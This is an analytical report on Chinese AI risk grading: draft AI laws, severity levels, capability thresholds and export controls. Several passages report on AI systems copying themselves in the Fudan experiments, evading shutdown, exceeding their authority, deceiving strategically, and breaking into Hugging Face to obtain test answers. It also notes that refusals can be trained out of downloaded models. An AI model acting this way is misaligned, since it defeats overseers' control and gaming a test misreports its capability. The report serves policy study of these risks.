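OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could rank near the bottom for severity on the guide's three measures, because it yielded little more than the answers to a test. It still caused alarm in China. The Ministry of State Security responded with a public safety notice on 5 August 2026, and China Central Television's report on the notice warned that runaway closed models might give no warning and be impossible to stop midway.

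The two pathogen cases involve the same model, conversation and capability. The level rises from the bottom of the scale to the top only when people fall ill. Severity levels can therefore cover a catastrophe of any size, but they rise only as the harm increases.

How much this matters depends on whether stopping the system also stops the harm. Suspending a chatbot that gives wrong doses prevents further poisonings, but suspending one that has already explained to a novice how to grow a pathogen doesn't stop the novice from growing it. If a model has copied itself to unknown servers, its developer may be unable to shut it down by the time anyone assigns a severity level.

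### The case for grading harm

An advantage of severity levels over capability tiers is that nobody has to use unreliable tests or rough proxies to predict what a model can do. For example, a provider that finds its users' medical records for sale can assign a severity level without knowing how capable its model is.

This also covers harm from less capable systems. A cheap model that floods a city with false evacuation orders would probably fall below any threshold for frontier capability, but it could cause a Level 1 incident. The guide would call for immediate reporting whether the cause was a highly capable model, a careless operator or a criminal with a stolen password.

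The other advantage is speed. Under the guide, companies should set up response teams, hold drills and decide in advance whom to call. AI Safety in China argues that this builds capacity the authorities could later use for frontier risks. This is plausible, because a company that has practised suspending its chatbot over a data leak will know who has the authority to suspend a runaway agent.

Europe and the American states use incident reporting alongside capability rules, and Zhang and colleagues compare the deadlines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule can apply before anyone is hurt, but only after an incident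 has created the danger.

### Warning signs and near misses

China's Emergency Response Law also covers sudden events that "cause or may cause" (造成或者可能造成) serious social harm, and the national plan uses the same definition. A model's break-in to a power company's network could therefore count as an emergency even if the model did not cut the supply, provided officials judged the potential harm serious enough.

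The plan has several other provisions for danger that has not yet become disaster:

- Authorities should look for early signs (苗头性信息) that could lead to an emergency and propose warnings.
- Officials issue warnings in four colours, from blue to red, according to urgency, how the situation is developing and the harm it could cause.
- An event that may develop into a major or extremely serious one requires an immediate report, whatever its present level.
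- In extreme events that combine low probability with high risk, officials should promptly raise the level of the response.

The last two could matter a lot for AI. A self-copying model that had done no damage might be rated "general" based on present harm, but an official who believed it could spread would have grounds to report it immediately. If the authorities treated it as an emergency, they could also respond at a higher level than the damage so far would justify.

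Other rules are narrower. MIIT's emergency plan for data security, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, defines an incident as an event that causes harm, without the words "or may cause". Under that definition, copying a database might not count as an incident if the thief was caught before using it, unless the theft itself counted as harm. The AI guide's own measures, business loss and social harm, also suit damage that has already occurred, although near misses might fit the general standard's category for latent hazards.

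Much would depend on whether a laboratory recognised a warning sign and told anyone. The national plan directs local governments to collect and pass on information, but they wouldn't know about a dangerous test result inside a company unless the company reported it. The plan also doesn't specify what an early sign of an AI emergency would look like, whereas for floods, officials can measure the height of a river.

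To fill this gap, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals, announce in advance which results call for stronger safeguards, and apply those safeguards when a model produces such results. They place this work in prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of emergency management, and compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

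The proposal fits the national plan well because officials are already supposed to act on early signs under that plan. It would also change what they look for. If the CAC decided that successful self-copying in a test required an immediate report, the Shanghai laboratory would have to report its model through the emergency system because of a capability, before the model had caused any damage.

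## Draft AI laws written by Chinese scholars

Current rules mostly let a laboratory's own ethics committee decide whether the laboratory may keep training a dangerous model. Some Chinese legal scholars would give the state more say in that decision. At least four groups of scholars have published draft AI laws since 2023, and they disagree about which systems need the strictest control.

None of these drafts has official force. Most of the authors are university professors and researchers, and the authorities have not yet published a draft of their own, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. But a national law could create a licensing requirement backed by heavy fines, and the drafts suggest where Chinese experts would apply it.

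### The negative list in the Model AI Law

The first draft came from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet law. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives the full text of version 1.0 of the Model Law, which the group published in August 2023. Its strictest tier is a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit. Chinese officials already use a negative list for investment, and companies need approval to enter the industries on it. Providers of AI products and services not on the Model Law's list would only have to file some details within ten working days of starting the service.

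A new National AI Office would lead the drafting of the list, publish it at least six months before the law took effect, and update it periodically. Article 23 requires the office to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if the AI were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized".

The second criterion closely follows the Data Security Law. It suits data better than it suits a model that copies itself to another server, because nobody has attacked or stolen that model. A chatbot that helps a terrorist with weapons fits the criterion better, since the terrorist is arguably using it illegally. The office could probably still list self-replicating models under the broad heading of national security, but neither criterion would prompt it to look for them.

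The permit would apply very early. Article 24 requires it before anyone begins "research and development or provision" of a listed product, so a laboratory couldn't avoid it by keeping a model in-house. The office would check the application within 10 working days and decide within another 45 days, or 55 if it needed an extension. Among other things, the applicant would need:

- a Chinese citizen in charge;
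- specialists in safety and human supervision;
- technical measures that keep the AI "safe and controllable";
- an emergency plan suited to the risks;
- a security assessment report.

A developer who went ahead without a permit would have to stop and could be fined up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. (The penalty clause cites Article 32, which lets the public ask questions about listed AI. It presumably means Article 24.)

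Requiring a permit before research begins makes it hard to grade by capability, because there is no model to test yet. The office would have to rely on a forecast, or on facts known in advance, such as the planned training computation or the type of product. Article 29 partly solves this by requiring a new application when "technological improvements", or changes in the setting or the users, alter the risks. If a permitted project produced a model that could copy itself, the laboratory would have a strong reason to apply again. TC260's January 2026 guide is weaker here, because a jump in capability leads to a retest, which may leave the old grade in place.

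Developers with permits would also have to evaluate safety during research, and providers with permits would have to ensure that people can intervene or take over "at any time" while the system runs automatically. The office could suspend a permit after a major security incident, or after repeated incidents or punishments, and revoke it if the developer failed to correct the problem.

The draft also lets regulators stop work whether or not the list covers it. Under Article 54, regulators who discover a significant risk can summon any developer and demand changes or an outside audit. If the office believes the work may cause harm, it can order a suspension. The office could therefore stop a self-copying model in the laboratory, before it caused damage, provided someone told the office about it.

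### Foundation models and later versions

Article 43 covers foundation models separately. Their developers must manage risks to national security and the public, stop serving customers who seriously break the law, and set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year. An analyst from Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, describes this as stricter oversight aimed at frontier capabilities but points out that the draft doesn't define "foundation model".

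The missing definition matters because Article 43 has no levels. The same duties would apply to a university's small language model and the most capable model in China if both counted as foundation models. Neither would need a permit unless the office put it on the negative list. The outside supervisors could learn about a dangerous test result before release, which would be useful, but the article doesn't give them the power to stop a project.

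The group released version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 on 29 March 2025. According to AI Safety in China, version 3.0 keeps the licensing system for high-risk applications and changes little in the earlier safety proposals. Its main addition is protection for whistleblowers who report potential major harms or the deliberate distortion of safety assessment results. Companies would need an internal reporting channel, and central government departments would have to set up their own. This would address a weakness in China's emergency planning, which is that officials may never hear about a dangerous test result unless the company reports it. For example, an engineer at the Shanghai laboratory could report the self-copying model directly to a central government department.

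Zhou went further in an essay in late 2025. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, he cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Strict criteria for triggering a suspension would be used to prevent abuse.

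Zhou's proposal to let the State Council stop a model is the most direct response to catastrophic AI risk from any of the scholars. It could become a capability trigger if the criteria included, for example, a model's success at copying itself or evading shutdown. But Zhou presents it as a further measure to follow a comprehensive AI law, so it would be an emergency power added to the licensing system. A model could remain outside the strictest tier until the State Council stopped it.

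### "Critical AI" in the 2024 scholars' draft

A second group took a different approach in March 2024. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, propose a tier called "critical AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the group. Article 50 puts four kinds of AI in the tier:

1. AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power or payment networks.
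2. AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom, dignity or similar interests.
3. Foundation models whose "compute, parameters, and scale of use" pass a certain level.
4. Anything else that laws or administrative regulations add.

The first two are familiar forms of application-based grading. The third is the closest these drafts come to a tier for frontier models, because a general-purpose model could qualify regardless of which sector uses it.

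The draft gives no figures and does not make clear how the three measures combine. Suppose officials set the thresholds at 10^25 operations of training computation, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ten million users. The Shanghai laboratory's model might meet the first two but fail the third because it has no users. If a model must meet all three, this one would stay out of the tier until it had ten million users. If one is enough, it would count as critical while still in the laboratory, but a simple foundation model with ten million users would also count as critical. Officials could also combine the measures into a single score, which would repeat the Framework's averaging problem.

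### Compute and size as proxies

Even if Article 50 is read as setting a capability tier, it relies on proxies for capability. "Compute" presumably means training computation, as in Europe, although the draft doesn't define it. If so, it would share the European threshold's weakness, which is that developers can also improve a model after its initial training.

Parameter count is a weaker proxy for capability than training computation. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size trained on 20 trillion tokens would use ten times as many, enough to cross the European threshold, and would probably be much more capable. A small model can also acquire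 some of a larger model's skills by training on the larger model's answers.

Scale of use measures how many people a model reaches, which is little indication of whether it could help one person make a nerve agent. It is also the easiest of the three measures for a developer to keep at zero while a model is in the laboratory.

These proxies would still be useful for deciding which models to test closely. A regulator can ask for a computation estimate before training ends, when there is no finished model to examine. The draft would work better if crossing the threshold led to tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results determined what the developer could do next.

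### What critical AI would have to do

The duties in the draft don't go that far. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to put a specialised team and a named person in charge of security, assess the risks at least once a year, prepare an emergency plan and report incidents. Providers would also have to register on a national platform. Officials would carry out their own assessments and random tests, and could commission an outside audit when necessary. If critical AI harmed someone, the provider would be liable unless it could prove it wasn't at fault.

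Many of these duties, including the specialised team and the yearly assessment, resemble those that the Cybersecurity Law places on operators of critical infrastructure. Such measures are good at protecting a system from attackers and would help keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model. But they include no specific test for whether the model could escape its developer or help a customer build a weapon.

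Under Article 49, critical AI would need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation requires one. The developer "may" interrupt a system in an emergency and must promptly restart it once the risk has passed. After a serious violation, regulators could order a company to suspend business and fine it up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. They couldn't order a suspension over a dangerous test result alone, because the company must have broken the law.

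Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results, and under Article 53, the provider has seven working days to register after it receives notice. The draft doesn't require developers to report that they have crossed the threshold, as European providers must, so an unreleased model could meet the definition without anyone in government knowing that it existed.

Article 77 covers "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. Developers must use value alignment (training a system to follow human values) and other methods to make such AI safe. They must also assess it regularly "based on risks and system capabilities" and report the results to the authorities, who could use those reports to identify critical models.

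The article is formally a capability trigger, since it covers systems based on their broad abilities, whatever their actual use. But today's ordinary chatbots arguably meet the definition too, so it wouldn't single out frontier models. The article also doesn't list the capabilities to test or specify which results should stop a project. Zhang Linghan and colleagues place it in a chapter on "special application scenarios", alongside medical AI and social media bots.

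The most serious gap is in Article 95, which excludes "AI scientific research activities" and "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. The Shanghai laboratory could argue that its unreleased model was research. The law does cover AI development, but the draft doesn't define the line between development and research, so much would depend on where officials drew it. If the laboratory later published the model's weights for free, the open-source exclusion could remove the model from the tier just as the laboratory lost control over who used it.

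It is unclear how far the open-source exclusion in Article 95 reaches. Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from one form of shared liability, which would be largely unnecessary if the law never applied to them. The drafters may have meant Article 95 to cover only a narrower group of free models. The answer would affect some of the most capable systems in the country. In September 2026, AI Safety in China published an article titled "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?"

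### The drafts of 2026

The third group, at Nanjing University, published a much shorter "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026. AI Safety in China describes it as a 13-page text that bans some uses and classes others as high-risk. Article 25 bans, among others, uses that harm national security or support terrorism. These bans would apply to a terrorist who used a model to make a weapon, but they don't assign the model itself to a risk tier.

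Article 26 defines most high-risk activities by their setting or effect, such as medicine, courts, infrastructure or threats to life. The last group covers activities that may create systemic risk through any of five capabilities: spreading material on a large scale, making automated decisions, deep synthesis, mobilising the public, or "cross-border diffusion". This wording comes close to a capability trigger because it doesn't name a sector. An autonomous agent might fall under automated decision-making, and one that copied itself to a foreign server might count as cross-border diffusion, though that phrase more likely refers to the spread of content or services. As in the rules on recommendation algorithms, most of the listed capabilities concern influence and reach.

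The Nanjing draft leaves the details to later rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed four parallel laws: the basic law and separate statutes on risk regulation, the public sector and promoting innovation. A test for dangerous capabilities would fit in the risk statute, so its absence from a short basic law is weak evidence that Chen's group would oppose one.

*浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (Red Star News, 2026) reports that Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes presented version 1.0 of their draft, with 99 articles in eight chapters, on 24 September. Caixin highlighted how the draft treats artists' work in training data, liability for wrong answers and victims of face-swapping videos. Scholars told the magazine that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

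A capability tier would be compatible with the purpose of the draft, even though it would add a procedure before launch. A law could spare thousands of small companies from repeated filings while requiring a few frontier laboratories to test their models.

Version 2.0, released on 7 November, added rules for agents. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, lists the main subjects as authorisation, access across different companies' apps, the legal effect of an agent's actions, and liability. In David Cowhig's translation of the article, users must be able to set an agent's task, the limits of its authority and how long it lasts, and they can also suspend or revoke that authority. Li Wenlong, the draft's author, gives the example of an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants, which may not go on to order a meal or pay for it.

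The same rules would bar an agent from expanding its authority by reinterpreting its task or calling on other tools. This is relevant to loss of control, because taking permissions without authorisation is one of the behaviours version 3.0 of the Framework describes. But the rules would apply equally to a simple shopping assistant and a frontier agent. A highly capable agent might also break them, so a developer would still need to test whether they held.

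None of these announced changes creates a tier for frontier models, loss of control or general-purpose AI. News coverage is an imperfect guide to a draft of 99 articles, because reporters have good reason to choose everyday examples, such as restaurant orders, over grading criteria. The coverage does show that version 2.0 adds detailed controls on what an agent may do for its user.

### How the proposed tiers compare

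None of the duties below would bind anyone unless the legislature enacted them.

| Proposal | What is graded? | What raises the grade? | Before or after release? | What duty would follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative list, Model Law 1.0 (2023) | Products and services | Importance, and harm from attack, theft or misuse | Before research begins | Permit, safety evaluation, human takeover |
| Foundation models, Model Law 1.0 (2023) | The model | Being a foundation model | During development | Risk management, outside supervision, yearly report |
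| Critical AI, scholars' draft (2024) | AI systems and foundation models | Setting, effect on people, or compute, parameters and scale of use | Possibly before, if officials identify it | Registration, yearly assessment, emergency plan |
| General AI, scholars' draft (2024) | The AI system | Broad cognitive capabilities | During development | Alignment, regular assessment, reports to officials |
| High-risk activities, Nanjing draft (2026) | The activity | Setting, effect on people, or capacity for influence and automated decisions | Duties cover both developers and later users | Duties that vary by role |
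| Agent rules, Zhejiang 2.0 (2026) | No grade | No grade | When someone provides or deploys an agent | Limits on authority, with new permission to exceed them |

The Model Law would impose the strongest duty, a permit before research, but it leaves the contents of its list to a future office. The 2024 draft has the clearest frontier category, large foundation models, but would mainly require registration and self-assessment. Combining the two would produce something close to a frontier licence, although it would still identify models by size and computation.

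### Signs of influence on official rules

The best evidence that the drafts have influenced an official tier is a similarity in wording. In March 2024, Zhang Linghan's group proposed registration for foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters and use. Six months later, version 1.0 of the Framework proposed its registration threshold for "computing and reasoning capacities". Neither proposal gave a number for its threshold.

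TC260 may have taken the idea from the scholars. Cheng Ying, who co-wrote their draft, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, which gave the draft at least a possible route to the government. But TC260 could also have found the idea abroad. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, which includes a compute threshold, three days before the scholars' draft appeared.

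The parallel on ethics review is weaker. Version 3.0 of the Model Law encouraged outside institutions to review projects for small companies without their own ethics committees, and the ministry's 2026 measures provide for outside service centres. The Model Law came first and could have influenced the measures, but shared review services are a fairly obvious solution, and they don't affect which models receive the strictest treatment.

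Other evidence also suggests that the scholars' drafts have had limited influence. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little effect on policymaking. Chinese regulators have continued to rely on filing and security assessment, and none of the rules in force contains a negative list or a category of critical AI. In spring 2026, as scholars published extensively on a possible AI law, two articles in state media called unified legislation premature or inadvisable because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

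Scholars don't all agree that China needs a comprehensive AI law. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024) records a joint forum held in 2024 by the drafters of the first two proposals. The journal's editors described support for speeding up legislation as the mainstream academic view, but by late 2025 Zhou acknowledged that the legal community had reached no consensus on whether to have a comprehensive law.

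Zhang and Zhou, who led the two drafts, also signed the 2025 *Science* article that praised China for regulating public services but not research. Zhang's draft already excluded research. Zhou's first draft would have required permits for research on anything on its negative list. A government that followed the *Science* article would have to drop or narrow that requirement, the only provision that could stop a dangerous project before it began.

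## Capability thresholds outside the official tiers

The scholars' drafts leave it to later rules to specify which test result should stop a project. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory (a nonprofit research institute) and Concordia AI gives an answer, though not a very exact one. The institute is unrelated to the imaginary Shanghai laboratory whose model copied itself to another server. Companies have also voluntarily held back or limited models, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls with numerical thresholds for AI models.

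### Yellow and red lines

The framework's central idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a research roadmap based on the principle that safety should improve in step with capability. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a yellow line is an earlier warning that a system's capabilities "approach a dangerous level". Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous checks and safety protocols.

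Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the full framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. A companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), followed in November 2026. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It adopts the capability thresholds of version 2.0 and explains what follows when a model crosses one. Its co-authors include staff of Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

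Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues quote a biological red line from the first version, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This red line describes weapons uplift, and a homework tutor could cross it as easily as a research tool.

The lines divide models into three zones.

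| Zone | Risk | If the developer controls access | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Deploy with standard measures | Full release, provided that the risk stays acceptable even after someone strips out the safeguards |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra safeguards | Check users' identities, restrict inputs and outputs, and oversee where the model runs | Release in stages or to approved users, or offer access online while evaluating the weights |
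| Red | Unacceptable | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

The red zone contains the instruction missing from TC260's Framework and its January guide, which is to stop.

### From a test result to a zone

Developers first identify the dangers a model might pose, then test for them before, during and after development. They interpret the results by considering the deployment environment, the possible sources of harm, and the "enabling capability", the ability that makes a particular harm possible. They pay most attention to bottlenecks. For example, if a novice could manage every step of making a pathogen except one, the model's skill at that step matters more than its general knowledge of biology.

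According to Zhang and colleagues, the first version prescribed two public tests for the biological red line. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench consists of biology research tasks. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but a high score doesn't show that a novice with the model's help would succeed in a real laboratory. They are better suited to a yellow line, which only needs to trigger closer examination by the developer.

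Open-weight models need a tougher test, because a criminal can download a model that refused to discuss weapons in its developer's tests and train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues want developers, before releasing a model, to train it to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result. The best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Keeping that knowledge out of the training data lasts much longer, though the model can still use dangerous information supplied through retrieval.

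Tse and colleagues also recommend measuring how much danger a model adds to what is already available. A model well below the frontier would get a simplified evaluation, which saves effort on models that change little. But five developers could each release a model slightly more helpful to a terrorist than the last, and every release would look acceptable on its own. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

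The yellow and red lines are mostly capability triggers, because a model can cross one before anyone has chosen an application for it. But in the open-weight version, developers make a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's capability, its environment and the likely attackers against society's resilience. The same model could fall below the line in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and above it in one that doesn't. That makes sense as risk analysis, but it gives a developer eager to release a model much room to argue that it falls below the line.

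The open-weight document also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is debatable, because although publishing a model may not make it more likely to resist shutdown, the developer can no longer try to shut down every copy.

### How close the models have come

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the lines to recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It found no models in the red zone, but the results varied considerably by type of risk.

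| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication and strategic deception | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical risks | The tests could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |

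The biological and chemical result is the hardest to interpret. The tests did not show that most models could help someone make a weapon, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* calls for more detailed study before anyone draws further conclusions. But a yellow line is meant as an early warning, so a cautious developer would treat "cannot rule out" as a reason for stronger safeguards, as several Western companies did that year.

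The laboratory has since repeated part of the exercise. Its February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five risk areas and adds a scenario for self-replication.

In late 2025, according to AI Safety in China, researchers from the laboratory and two partners tested seven frontier models in PACEbench, a set of simulated cyberattacks on networks with several machines and working defences. The models could exploit some individual weaknesses, but none got past the defences, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. That conclusion was soon out of date, as OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face by July 2026.

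#### State-affiliated tests of coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, has tested how readily models help with cyberattacks. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes.

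CAICT, a state-affiliated body, had therefore assigned risk levels to models based on their behaviour in tests, regardless of where they might be used, such as in a hospital or a bank. But these levels are separate from TC260's five, and a "high" rating doesn't require the developer to do anything. The ratings also don't separate what a model can do from what it refuses to do, so a model that could write excellent malware but always refused would probably receive a low risk rating unless someone removed the refusals.

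#### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models over time and gives each one a risk index for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers an early round of results, reports that the highest index in each area had risen in a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

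Scores on the index for three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, spiked early and then declined in some areas, while scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. GPT and Claude were among the most capable models available, so the index must reflect safeguards as well as capability. This is fair to a company that controls access to its model, but it could be misleading for open-weight models, because a determined user may be able to remove the safeguards.

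In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise might come from changes between versions, but the direction matches the earlier results, and it is now harder to argue that models are far from the thresholds. Crossing the threshold has no automatic consequence, because Concordia AI has no authority over developers.

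#### The Fudan self-replication experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had crossed a red line by copying themselves. They gave each system access to a computer, told it to replicate, and counted a trial as successful only if a separate copy was running. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 90% of trials and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 in 50%. In a larger study the next year, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

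Sceptics object that copying files and starting a program are ordinary tasks for a software agent, especially one told to do so and given access to its own weights. To escape a real company, a model would also have to get its weights past security, find and pay for a server, and avoid discovery. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests these steps separately. The institute found that models could already do many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

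The objection seems right about what the experiments proved. They did show that once a model has its weights and a suitable machine, copying is no longer much of an obstacle. Preventing it then depends mostly on security around the weights.

The disagreement also affects anyone who wants to write a capability trigger. Fudan's researchers declared the self-replication line crossed, but seven months later Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most models in the green zone for the same danger. A rule that mentions only "self-replication" could cover models that can copy themselves when told to, or only those that can escape and survive without help, which is a very different threshold.

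### What companies have done

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a US-based nonprofit, compared AI developers' safety policies and found no public safety framework for three of them, apparently DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives visitors' impressions of Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. In it, Graylin writes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people at the laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a company short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly.

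The AI Industry Alliance organises voluntary safety commitments, and 13 Chinese companies signed a set covering AI agents in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier text in which signatories are asked to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent it "in high-risk scenarios". They read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. It may be, but "high-risk scenarios" is a term from application-based grading, and neither phrase specifies which test result should delay a release.

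Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 came closer to applying a threshold. The company cited dual-use risks and, as Tse and colleagues describe it, proceeded in stages:

1. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings.
2. Z.AI opened access to more users, including through its API, which lets other companies' software use a model running on Z.AI's computers.
3. It published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations and preparations for release.

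The framework prescribes this for open-weight models in the yellow zone. Z.AI's stated reason also concerned the model's capabilities, since nobody had deployed it yet. But Tse and colleagues mention no score that triggered the delay, so the delay is better described as a judgement about capability than as the result of a fixed capability trigger. Z.AI also chose the partners and decided when the evaluations were complete.

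Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, with open weights in July 2026. According to *China: AI's open weights and closed doors* (2026), a note by the risk consultancy AKE, independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. In October, Concordia AI reported curbs on cyber offence in Kimi.

A limit of this kind restricts a type of help, so Moonshot could introduce it without first measuring how good the model is at hacking. It is also hard to enforce. If the limit is part of Moonshot's own service, it doesn't apply to anyone who runs a downloaded copy. If it is part of the model's training, a skilled user may be able to remove it with further training.

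### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Companies can't export prohibited technologies and need permission to export restricted ones.

The draft contains the numbers that TC260 left out of the registration threshold in its first Framework. 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the proposal, describes these AI entries among others:

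| Technology | What defines the entry | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on the state's "core data" | The training data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Setting and measured capability | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Function | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Function | Restricted |
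| Core technology of large models | At least 10^26 operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a capability ranking in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Agent technology | Measured performance at planning, teamwork or using tools | Restricted |

The entry covers a large model that meets any one of three conditions. The computation threshold is the same as California's. Unlike the "critical AI" tier in the 2024 scholars' draft, the entry has no condition about users, so an unreleased model could qualify.

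The size condition will cover models that the computation condition misses. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text, so training them takes much less computation. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24. That is less than a tenth of the computation threshold, although the model is well over the size limit.

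The agent entries are more original. One covers planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90% success rate on the parts. Another covers at least 60 agents working together, and a third covers systems that can use at least 200 outside tools. TC260 has struggled to define "intelligence level", and here two ministries have set out a way to measure part of it. A laboratory could dispute the test conditions, since 20 steps of booking a holiday are easier than 20 steps of repairing a power station, but these thresholds are much more specific than "a high degree of autonomy".

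#### Danger or the loss of technology

Officials have given both misuse and national security as reasons for revising China's export controls. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports concern about "misuse and abuse". The Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cite national security and keeping core technologies in the country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

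The entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities concern dangerous abilities, though a government might also restrict them to keep useful cyber tools for itself. The other criteria mostly suggest a concern with losing technology. The prohibition on models trained with core data protects the data, and the top-ten condition protects a lead over competitors. A Chinese model that falls to eleventh place because other companies' models improve no longer meets that condition, even though it is as dangerous as before.

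AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through an API. A foreign terrorist could therefore ask a restricted model for help over the internet without this counting as an export. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source release.

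荣智慧 applies this to particular models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the exemption covers the open-source versions of the first two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, is also exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because its weights are private. If the purpose were to prevent misuse, this would be backwards, since Baidu can still cut off a dangerous user of ERNIE, but nobody can recall the published weights of the other three.

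Future open releases may face somewhat more scrutiny. AsiaOne reports simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests publishing a model for the first time could require some form of approval. A licensing officer might then ask about weapons uplift, although none of the reported conditions for large models requires testing for it.

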